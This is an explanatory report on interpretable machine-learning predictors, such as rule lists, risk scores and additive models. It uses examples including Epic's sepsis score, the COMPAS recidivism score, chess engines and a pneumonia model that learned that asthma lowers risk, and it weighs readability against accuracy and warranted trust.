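# Interpretable predictors: what they offer for trust in high-stakes decisions and for human learning

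## What an interpretable predictor is and why people want one

A predictor is a system that takes a description of a case and returns a forecast or a score. Hospitals use predictors to estimate which patients will get worse, lenders to estimate who will repay, and American courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend. Chess programs also contain a predictor, the evaluation function, which scores a position by which side stands better and by how much. An interpretable predictor is one whose own calculation a person can read and follow, because its designers kept its form simple or structured. Some people want such a predictor so they can decide when to rely on its result, while others, in quite different positions, want to learn from it.

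A doctor on a hospital ward might use software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100 and updates the scores every fifteen minutes. When a patient's score crosses the alert line, she has a few minutes to decide whether to act. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but most patients who set off such alerts do not have it, and needless antibiotics and tests have their own drawbacks. This software is made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's count of 731 hospitals using it as of August 2025.

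Suppose a chess student is reviewing a game he lost with an engine, a program that analyses positions. It scores the position he chose at +0.2 and one he rejected at +1.4, counted in pawns. He has no reason to doubt the ranking, since the best engines are far stronger than any human player, but he doesn't know why the rejected position is better. He can't use the engine at his next tournament, and the scores alone won't help him find the right move in a different position.

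The doctor needs to know when to rely on the score, while the student needs knowledge that still works without the machine, so an explanation that helps one can be useless to the other. If the doctor learned that the score is unreliable for patients just out of surgery, she would make better decisions without learning anything about sepsis. The student would get almost nothing from a list of the engine's rare blunders. The doctor and the student also have different amounts of time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) makes this point about explanations in general, noting that someone deciding at a bedside must understand quickly, while a scientist may spend hours or days on a model's outputs.

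### Readable predictors, black boxes and explanations

A readable predictor can be very small. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that uses three rules to predict re-arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data.

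A black box is a predictor whose calculation people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Epic's sepsis software gives an example of each. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A doctor could read a table of these weights, but the formula is proprietary, so it is a black box to anyone Epic hasn't shown it to. The 2022 version uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Even if Epic published every tree, a doctor would have little hope of following the whole calculation.

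When people cannot follow how a black box calculates its output, they often turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a game-playing system in which one model chooses the actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, gives a verbal reason for each. These reasons may sound like a good player's even if they have no connection with how the first model chose its actions.

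Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the predictor actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry that a judge could mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score for the real grounds for that score. They also use a thought experiment to show that better decisions in a user study do not prove that an explanation is faithful. In it, an explainer highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the predictor is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation reveals the errors, even though no highlight reflects anything the predictor did.

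The three-rule list hardly has this problem, because the rules are the predictor, and this is a large part of Rudin's case for readable models. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. Their example is attention mechanisms, the parts of a language network that weight some words of the input more than others. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable for explanations of complex models, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input.

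Simulatability is a person's ability to work out what the predictor will return for a new case. Anyone can do this with Rudin's list. For example, a 30-year-old with one prior offence matches none of the rules, so the prediction is no arrest. Lipton describes simulatability as being able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time, and concludes that no type of model is inherently readable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simulatability also doesn't show that a predictor is good, since a person can simulate a bad one perfectly.

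A person can also follow a model's calculation without learning how the world works. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Every weight is visible, but a reader who treated the vaccination weight as a fact about vaccines could be badly wrong. Rudin makes the same distinction when she notes that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, rather than how the world works. Understanding the model is often enough for the doctor, but the student wants to understand chess itself.

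Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because what counts as readable depends on the field. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by the categories Lipton set out ten years earlier.

### What "trust" means

Much of the literature promises that interpretability will increase trust, but this is hard to assess because "trust" can mean several things. It can be a feeling, which researchers measure by questionnaire. It can also be a behaviour, usually called reliance, which they measure by watching whether people follow the predictor's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI means explainable AI, warns that researchers risk confusing the two. This matters in practice because a doctor may say they deeply distrust the sepsis score and still order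 antibiotics every time it rises. A survey of experiments, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found several studies in which the questionnaires and the behaviour disagreed.

Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. Warranted trust is reliance that matches how reliable the predictor is in the case at hand. The most common failure is overreliance, which means following a predictor when it is wrong, but ignoring a sound predictor is also a failure. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) adds that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If a doctor trusts a score because the screen looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the score is good, because she would trust a bad score presented the same way. The paper proposes testing for this by measuring people's trust before and after making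 the system worse or better. If their trust doesn't change, it didn't depend on the system's quality.

Jacovi and Miller give another example that is close to the doctor's situation. In it, a predictor answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. A user then learns from an explanation that the predictor does much better on some kinds of case than on others. The user can now rely on it where it is strong and ignore it elsewhere, even though its accuracy has not changed. On this view, users need to know the pattern that separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

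People may trust a physician for her long record of correct diagnoses, or because she backs her claims with respectable studies. They can likewise judge a predictor by its results on past cases or by reasoning they can see. According to Jacovi and Miller, visible reasoning supports trust only if the reader understands the predictor's true reasoning and it matches what the reader already believes sound reasoning on the matter looks like. A layperson who doesn't know what sound medical reasoning looks like may therefore follow every branch of a small medical decision tree and still have no grounds for trusting it.

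I take this to be the deepest difference between the two people at the start.

The doctor checks the predictor against what she already knows. If a score rises as blood pressure falls, she knows from her training that this makes sense. The student is trying to learn what he does not yet know, so when the engine's calculation conflicts with his beliefs, he cannot tell from reading it whether he has found an insight or a defect. His confidence in the calculation has to come from the engine's results.

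### Why a good test score may not settle the matter

One objection is that people don't need to be able to read a predictor if it does well on cases its developers held back for testing. Lipton points out that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes matter little or because long use has shown that the system works. Examples include machines that sort mail by postal code and systems that warn aircraft of collisions.

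The sepsis score is different, partly because a hospital's patients may differ from those in the developer's data. The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures with those of outside researchers. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model. The outside studies, covering more than 900,000 patients, averaged 0.65, and single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

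A predictor can also rank patients well overall and still be wrong about most of those it flags when the condition is rare. This matters because doctors have to respond to individual flagged patients, whatever the model's average performance. Wong and colleagues tested the newer model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement. They then set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, and the alert catches about 25 of them. It also goes off for about 17% of the other 959, producing roughly 163 false alarms, so only 13% of flagged encounters turn out to be sepsis. At the best of the four sites, the figure was 26%.

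Finally, the person deciding often knows things that the predictor does not take into account. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. If they could read the formula, they would see that it omits the seriousness of the crime, and could avoid both leaving it out and counting it twice.

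Some of these arguments favour readability more than others. A hospital can find out whether a predictor performs differently there by testing it on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Reading the predictor helps more with problems that a test doesn't measure. Wong and colleagues suggest that the first sepsis model may have done poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score based on them partly reflects what doctors already suspect. Someone reading a list of the inputs could have raised that concern before any patient data came in.

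### How researchers framed the question

In 2016 Lipton complained that researchers were praising interpretability without saying what it was for, and he distinguished several motives for wanting it. Besides trust, he listed the hope of finding causes, the wish for models that hold up when conditions change, fairness, and what he called informativeness. Informativeness is what the chess student wants, and Lipton's own example is a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, even a good one, she gets nothing she can combine with what she already knows. Lipton thought all these motives came from a mismatch between what developers train and test a model to do and what people want from it in use.

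Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly traced the demand for interpretability to what they called incompleteness. They argued that nobody can write down everything that safety, fairness or scientific understanding requires, so people ask for explanations to see what the written objective left out. Their more lasting contribution was to ask for evidence of interpretability, because researchers tended to declare a class of models interpretable simply because it looked that way. They proposed testing explanations on experts doing their real work or, more cheaply, on lay people doing simplified tasks, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. They thought measures that involve no people, such as the number of rules in a list, would be most useful after experiments with people had validated them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model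 Interpretability*, also held that users' behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should define what is interpretable.

Rudin's paper argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. In her experience, readable models are seldom less accurate. Others doubt that trust depends on being able to read the model. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues in its subtitle that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient, and it collects confident claims to the contrary, including a journal editorial that called opening up algorithms a necessary first step. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical effect, and they want to judge it by the decisions it makes possible, including better-calibrated trust.

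Learning from machines is a more recent research aim. The talk *Alignment and Interpretability* illustrates it with "move 37", which startled professional players when the Go program AlphaGo played it in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The speaker suggests that if people could learn the rationale behind such a move, they could do the same in medicine and science.

The case for interpretable predictors rests on two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that inspecting a predictor's workings produces warranted trust. If so, people who can see the workings should follow the predictor more often when it is right, and less often when it is wrong, than people who see only its output. It is not enough that they feel more confident or follow it more overall. The second is that inspection lets people learn. If so, people who have studied the workings should later do better on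 new cases, without the predictor, than people who saw only its answers.

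## How readable predictors are built and what they cost in accuracy

If a hospital replaced its sepsis software with a readable predictor that missed more cases, patients would be worse off, however well doctors understood it. Whether readability reduces accuracy depends on how developers build the predictor and what data they have. Most work on readable predictors uses tables in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it.

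### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. The short list for predicting re-arrest in the previous section came from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. The list has three rules and a default:

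- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Two invented defendants show how the list works. Dana is a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences. The rule for young men doesn't apply to her, but the next one does, so the list predicts arrest and the remaining rules don't matter. Ruth is a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. She is not male, she is too young for the second rule, and she has too few offences for the rule that requires more than three, so the list predicts no arrest. This looks odd, because Ruth is younger than Dana and has a longer record. Anyone who reads the list can notice this and ask why.

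It comes from what CORELS minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The training cases are the past records from which the algorithm learns, and the developer sets λ (lambda) in advance. With λ = 0.01, each rule adds as much to a list's total as getting 1% of the training cases wrong, so the algorithm keeps a rule only if it removes at least that much error. Suppose the best three-rule list gets 34% of cases wrong and the best four-rule list gets 33.4% wrong. Their totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.370 and 0.334 + 0.04 = 0.374, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list. With λ = 0.005, the value that Angelino and colleagues used for these data, the totals would be 0.355 and 0.354, and it would choose the longer list. If the data contain few women like Ruth, a rule for them can't correct enough predictions to be included, however sensible it may look.

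Finding the best list is hard because there are so many. In the main re-arrest experiment, CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, which make roughly 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and 211 million of four. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and discards most of them early. Later rules can't change the decisions made by earlier ones, so the errors on the cases decided so far, plus λ for each rule so far, set a minimum total for every longer list with the same opening rules. If that minimum is worse than the total for the best complete list found so far, CORELS drops every list with that opening at once. It also avoids duplicate work on lists that contain the same rules in a different order.

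When CORELS has nothing left to examine, it has proved that no other list it could have built from those conditions has a lower total. It usually found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. Older methods for growing decision trees add whichever condition helps most at each step, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. The proof applies only to the training cases, not to new defendants. Still, if the best possible short list predicts badly, a developer knows that the problem is the data or the limit on length, and that more searching won't help.

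### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives points for a handful of facts, and the user adds them up. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole violations, in which a man's predicted risk rose if he was a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Doctors use hundreds of scoring systems. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk from five facts about a patient, such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Its totals run from 0 points (a risk of 1.9%) to 6 points (18.2%). A panel of experts chose the facts and the points.

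Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, built an algorithm called RiskSLIM that chooses them from data. From the records of 22,530 released prisoners, it produced this score for arrest within three years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
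| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 23 with six prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has 3 points and a risk of 88.1%. A man who leaves at 45 with three prior arrests, again none under a local ordinance, has 1 − 1 = 0 points and a risk of 26.9%. A parole officer can calculate the score on paper and see how much each fact counts.

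RiskSLIM minimises a sum much like that of CORELS:

average logistic loss + C₀ × number of facts that receive points

Here C₀ serves the same purpose as λ, and the points for each fact must be a small whole number, from −5 to 5 in the main experiments. The logistic loss for one case is log(1 + exp(−y × s)), where s is the total of the points plus a constant, and y is +1 if an arrest followed and −1 if it did not. The loss is much larger when a confident prediction is wrong. At a predicted risk of 88.1%, it is 0.13 if an arrest follows and 2.13 if none does. Minimising the loss therefore moves the predicted risks towards the true rates. A score is calibrated when the two match, so that, for example, about 27% of people with a predicted risk of 27% are arrested again.

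The usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression, whose weights are decimals, and round them. Ustun and Rudin tested several versions of it, allowing at most five facts. On the re-arrest data they got these results for new cases, where calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Round each weight to the nearest whole number | 0.555 | 7.3% |
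| Stretch the weights so that the largest is 5, then round | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| Give every chosen fact plus or minus 1 | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust the points, keep the best | 0.676 | 1.4% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4% |

Plain rounding fails because any weight smaller than 0.5 becomes zero. On the re-arrest data, it left only one fact in the final score. On data from bank marketing calls, it removed every fact, so every client had the same predicted 11.9% chance of opening an account. That score was useless but almost perfectly calibrated, since 11.3% of clients did open one. Calibration therefore has to be read together with the AUROC.

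Scaling up the weights before rounding keeps the small ones but distorts the probabilities. Suppose a regression gives two facts weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If both are present and the constant is zero, the sum is 0.7 and the risk is 67%. Multiplying the weights by ten gives whole-number points of 5 and 2, but the sum is now 7 and the risk 99.9%. People are still ranked in the same order, which explains the respectable AUROC, but the stated risks become far too extreme.

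RiskSLIM's advantage over careful rounding is smaller. The method that rounds 1,100 regressions was better calibrated than RiskSLIM on the re-arrest data, though it ranked people less well. On the marketing data, the two tied at an AUROC of 0.760. RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the six datasets and the best AUROC on five. Ustun and Rudin admit that their baselines leave out the judgement human experts bring to a score.

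Solving the problem directly also lets developers add their own requirements. They might require the score to include high blood pressure whenever it includes sex, or limit how differently it treats two groups. The main drawback is computing time. After 20 minutes on a set of spam emails, RiskSLIM had a good score but could not prove that it was close to the best possible. *FasterRisk* (2022) names scale as the method's major challenge.

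### Additive models

Points work well for yes-or-no facts but less well for body temperature, because both a fever and an abnormally low temperature are bad signs. An additive model uses a separate curve to score each fact, then adds the scores. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, writes this as f(x) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ), plus an error term. A linear regression would multiply each X by a fixed weight instead of using curves.

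Statisticians have long fitted such curves with splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end, and penalized them for bending too much. A newer method, the explainable boosting machine, uses the boosting technique behind Epic's 2022 sepsis model. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) describes this method as the state of the art for this form. Neural additive models train a small neural network for each curve.

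Suppose a developer wants to predict deaths in hospital from age, blood pressure and temperature. The boosting algorithm starts by giving every patient the same risk. It then adjusts that risk using age alone, raising it slightly for age bands where more patients died than predicted and lowering it where fewer did. It does the same for blood pressure, using the errors that remain, then for temperature, then for age again, for thousands of rounds. Because each step uses only one variable, the adjustments for age add up to a single curve of risk against age that a doctor can look at.

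To get a prediction, the user reads one height off each curve and adds the heights to a starting level. With a starting level of −3, an 80-year-old might get +0.9 for age, +1.4 for a systolic blood pressure of 85 and −0.2 for a normal temperature. These invented numbers sum to −0.9, which the logistic formula converts to a risk of about 29%. Low blood pressure raised the risk most. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) notes that the curves are the fitted quantities themselves, unlike post-hoc summaries of a black box. The curves are therefore faithful in the sense of the previous section. The next section describes a pneumonia model whose curves revealed a dangerous pattern.

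A model that adds separate curves together can lose accuracy when facts interact. Suppose either of two sedatives adds 0.2 to a patient's total when taken alone, but the two add 2.5 when taken together. Separate curves can't represent this, because one drug's contribution can't depend on whether the patient also takes the other. Developers can add a term for the pair, drawn as a coloured grid instead of a curve. But 30 facts make 435 possible pairs, and Zapata Gonzalez lists interactions among the things that make additive models hard to interpret. Even without interactions, a model with 200 curves would be tedious to check.

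### Readable steps inside a neural network

All of these forms need columns that already mean something to people, and a photograph or an X-ray has none. A concept bottleneck model tries to create them by using a neural network to turn the image into a short list of named concepts. For a knee X-ray, these might include the narrowing of the joint and the size of any bone spurs. A second, usually simple, predictor then estimates the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see how the answer changes. Training such a model usually requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer, which can be expensive. The step from image to concepts also remains a black box, and the concept values can also contain extra information about the answer, so a bone-spur value of 0.7 may reflect more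 than the size of the spurs.

Rudin describes another design, from her own group, that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network measures how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble typical examples from each species, then predicts the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. The comparisons are therefore part of how the network makes its prediction, not an explanation added afterwards. But a person still can't follow how the network calculates how similar two throats are.

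### The evidence that readability costs nothing

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that once such data is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list. She adds that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box.

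Her best-known example is predicting re-arrest in Broward County, Florida. Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS, the proprietary court score, was right 66.0% if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of re-arrest. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one test part to another, so this is a tie. The CORELS lists use only age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, which leaves plenty of room for the data-entry errors discussed in the next section.

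This comparison has less to do with complexity than it seems. As Rudin herself points out, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning method, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. The tie shows that a secret formula with a long questionnaire was no more accurate than a short public one, but not that a complicated model would have done no better.

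In the same experiment, Angelino and colleagues also ran random forests, which average many decision trees, and several other algorithms that are hard to follow. They found no significant differences in accuracy. But they gave these algorithms the facts as yes-or-no conditions, such as "aged 21 to 22", and ran most of them at default settings. A black box that could use a person's exact age and full history might have been more accurate.

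A more flexible model might not have predicted much better, though. Every method in the experiment was wrong about a third of the time, and Angelino and colleagues say that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions. Much of what determines whether someone is arrested again is never recorded, and added flexibility can't make up for that missing information.

Rudin's other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The team had messy repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and rebuilding the inputs. The most accurate predictors the team found were small models with meaningful features. This is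 a good reason to use readable models during development, but a weaker reason to use one in the finished product, since a black box can train on the corrected data too. Given the 1% figure, though, a black box would probably have gained little here.

Rudin also helped build the additive model that won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, and Rudin reports that readable models did just as well. So most of this evidence comes from one researcher and her collaborators, who chose the problems and built the readable models. She makes a similar complaint about the other side, arguing that machine learning papers exaggerate differences between methods by choosing favourable datasets and tuning their own method more carefully than its rivals.

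*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an older result from outside Rudin's group. The statistician David Hand compared simple and complex models on a large public collection of datasets, and the simple ones often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of the complex ones. This supports Rudin's view that simple models can reach most of the accuracy. But the remaining gap of up to a tenth could matter a great deal in a hospital that screens tens of thousands of patients a year.

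### The Rashomon set

Rudin gives a general argument for expecting accurate readable models to exist. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set is the set of all predictors whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. If the best predictor is wrong 33% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every predictor, of any form, that is wrong at most 34% of the time.

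When data are limited and outcomes are noisy, a very large number of predictors can be almost as accurate as the best one. A few thousand records are too few to distinguish between predictors that differ only on rare kinds of case, or that disagree about people whose outcomes are almost equally likely to go either way. Neural networks, random forests and other algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data by quite different calculations, and Rudin takes this as a sign that many such predictors exist.

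Simple predictors are scattered among all the possible ones, so a small Rashomon set could easily contain none of them. A large and varied set is more likely to contain one, because it probably includes some complicated predictors that a simpler one can imitate closely. If the simpler predictor's accuracy is still within the margin, it belongs to the set too. Finding it may still require a hard search, which is why algorithms like CORELS matter to the argument.

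Rudin presents this as an argument about what is likely. It is usually impossible to measure the whole set, and even an enormous set can lack a model as short as a three-rule list. The argument also doesn't establish how large an accuracy margin people should accept. A margin of one percentage point may be harmless when a bank picks customers for a marketing call, but not when a hospital screens for cancer.

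Rudin sees a large set of accurate models as an advantage because experts can choose the one that suits them best. But it also makes it harder to learn about the world from any one model. If many predictors are about equally accurate but work differently, the accuracy of the readable one an algorithm happened to return is no reason to think it describes the world better than the others do. In a small example, Angelino and colleagues trained on different parts of the same Florida records, and seven of the ten runs gave essentially one list while three gave another with an extra rule. A judge can use either list, but a criminologist shouldn't infer much from whether the extra rule appears.

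### Newer black boxes for tables

Rudin, writing in 2018, describes the Rashomon set by how close its models come to the accuracy of boosted trees, then the usual standard for tables. That standard has since moved, as developers now train large neural networks in advance on many tables. These networks, called tabular foundation models, take in a new table of past cases and predict the missing outcomes without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the model beat tuned boosted trees on more than 100 business and healthcare tasks, though the data are proprietary and the test is the developers' own.

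Other comparisons point the same way, with exceptions. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores on 49 classification datasets for TabPFN and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes scores for XGBoost and TabPFN-3 on eight medical datasets. The table below shows five of them, including MIMIC and eICU, which are large collections of hospital records. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

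| Source | Data | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* | 49 datasets, average | 0.828 | 0.854 |
| *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* | Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| | Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| | Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| | MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| | eICU | 0.792 | 0.759 |

Tabular foundation models outperform conventional methods more consistently in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUROC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in the comparison, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

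Many of these developers also report results on a public benchmark introduced in *TabArena* (2025), which ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A random forest at default settings is rated 1000, and a method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win ten times for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the 2025 results, the best neural network scored 1569 and the best boosted trees 1532, after tuning and combining several versions of each. *TabAbax* (2026) lists 99 methods on the benchmark's classification datasets, and the second version of TabPFN, released only a year earlier, has an average rank of about 50.

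Elo ratings make gaps look large because they count wins and ignore margins. A method that is better by 0.001 on every dataset wins every time. The benchmark also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. For the best boosted trees of 2025, this was 8.3%. If those trees were wrong in 10% of cases, the best available method would be wrong in about 9.2%.

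All these figures compare one black box with another, so they bear on readable models only indirectly, by changing the accuracy those models have to match. In 2018, a rule list or additive model that tied with XGBoost would have counted as losing no accuracy. If it still ties with XGBoost, it is now 0.026 behind the leader on an average dataset in the *Mechanistic Study* results, and 0.03 ahead of TabPFN-3 on the eICU records. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) lists the explainable boosting machine among the methods it compares on TabArena, so developers can directly measure how much accuracy additive models lose on the same datasets and under the same rules.

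For a hospital, how well a model works locally may matter more than a difference of this size. The performance of Epic's first sepsis model varied far more from one hospital to another than XGBoost and TabPFN differ on any row of the table, though this comparison is rough because the table's scores may not all use the same measure. A readable model could make up for a slightly lower benchmark score if it helps staff notice why it fails at their hospital. Much of this report is about whether readable models provide that help.

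### Images, text and other raw data

Images pose a different difficulty. The brightness of one pixel barely helps to determine whether a photograph shows a sparrow, and if the bird moves slightly to the left, every relevant pixel changes. A rule about one pixel, or a curve for each pixel, is therefore unreliable. The same is true of single letters in a text. Useful features combine many pixels or letters, and deep neural networks succeed because they learn those features themselves. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and Zapata Gonzalez's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is likewise limited to tables, as opposed to images and natural language.

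Rudin replies that developers can build some readability into a network without losing accuracy. She reports that the networks that compare parts of images have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which her group derived them. But these networks are less readable than a rule list, which lets a person follow the whole path from the facts to the prediction. A person can follow only the last stage of the network's calculation, and has to trust the way it measures which parts of two pictures are alike.

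Some researchers think that readability should give way in such cases. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that models like short rule lists cannot handle many interesting real-world problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. That principle is hard to reject, but patients' outcomes depend on more than a predictor's accuracy. A readable but slightly less accurate score could lead to better treatment if doctors were better at spotting its mistakes, or to worse treatment if being able to read it made them too confident.

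### Where the claim holds

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns and an outcome that depends heavily on things nobody recorded. Re-arrest is the clearest case, and some problems in credit and medicine look similar. In these cases, the data can't support fine distinctions between models, and the Rashomon set is probably large. A developer who starts with a black box has skipped the easy step of checking whether a readable model predicts as well.

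It is less certain for large tables with many interacting columns, where newer black boxes have a small but fairly regular lead over boosted trees. Even a small lead may be worth having for a lender with millions of customers. Such cases need a direct comparison rather than a general argument. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing black boxes for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem, so that buyers would know how much accuracy the extra complexity had gained.

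For raw images, sound and text, the claim holds only in its weaker form, in which people can read some of the steps. The same is true of chess positions, even though every piece has a name. A knight's value depends on where nearly all the other pieces stand, so a sum of separate curves misses much of what matters in a position. Chess programmers have largely replaced their hand-written evaluation functions with neural networks, as a later section describes, so the student at the start of this report is trying to learn from a black box.

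## Checking a predictor before use and contesting its results

A hospital can test any predictor on past patients. If the predictor is readable, staff can also check whether what it learned makes sense. The best-known fault found by reading a predictor after tests had failed to reveal it comes from an American project on pneumonia in the mid-1990s.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and includes 46 facts about each, from age and history of asthma to blood tests and X-ray findings. The project's researchers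 trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and held back the rest for testing.

Neural networks predicted best. On this dataset, a network's AUROC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, and on another of the project's datasets it was 0.86 against 0.77. The team also tried a program that learned if-then rules, which was less accurate but produced rules people could read. One of the rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

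Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took this rule to its doctors, who thought it over and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. The early, aggressive treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

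A model that repeats this pattern describes the past accurately but is dangerous to use. It predicts a low risk for asthmatics, so a hospital that relied on it would send them home without the treatment that made their risk low.

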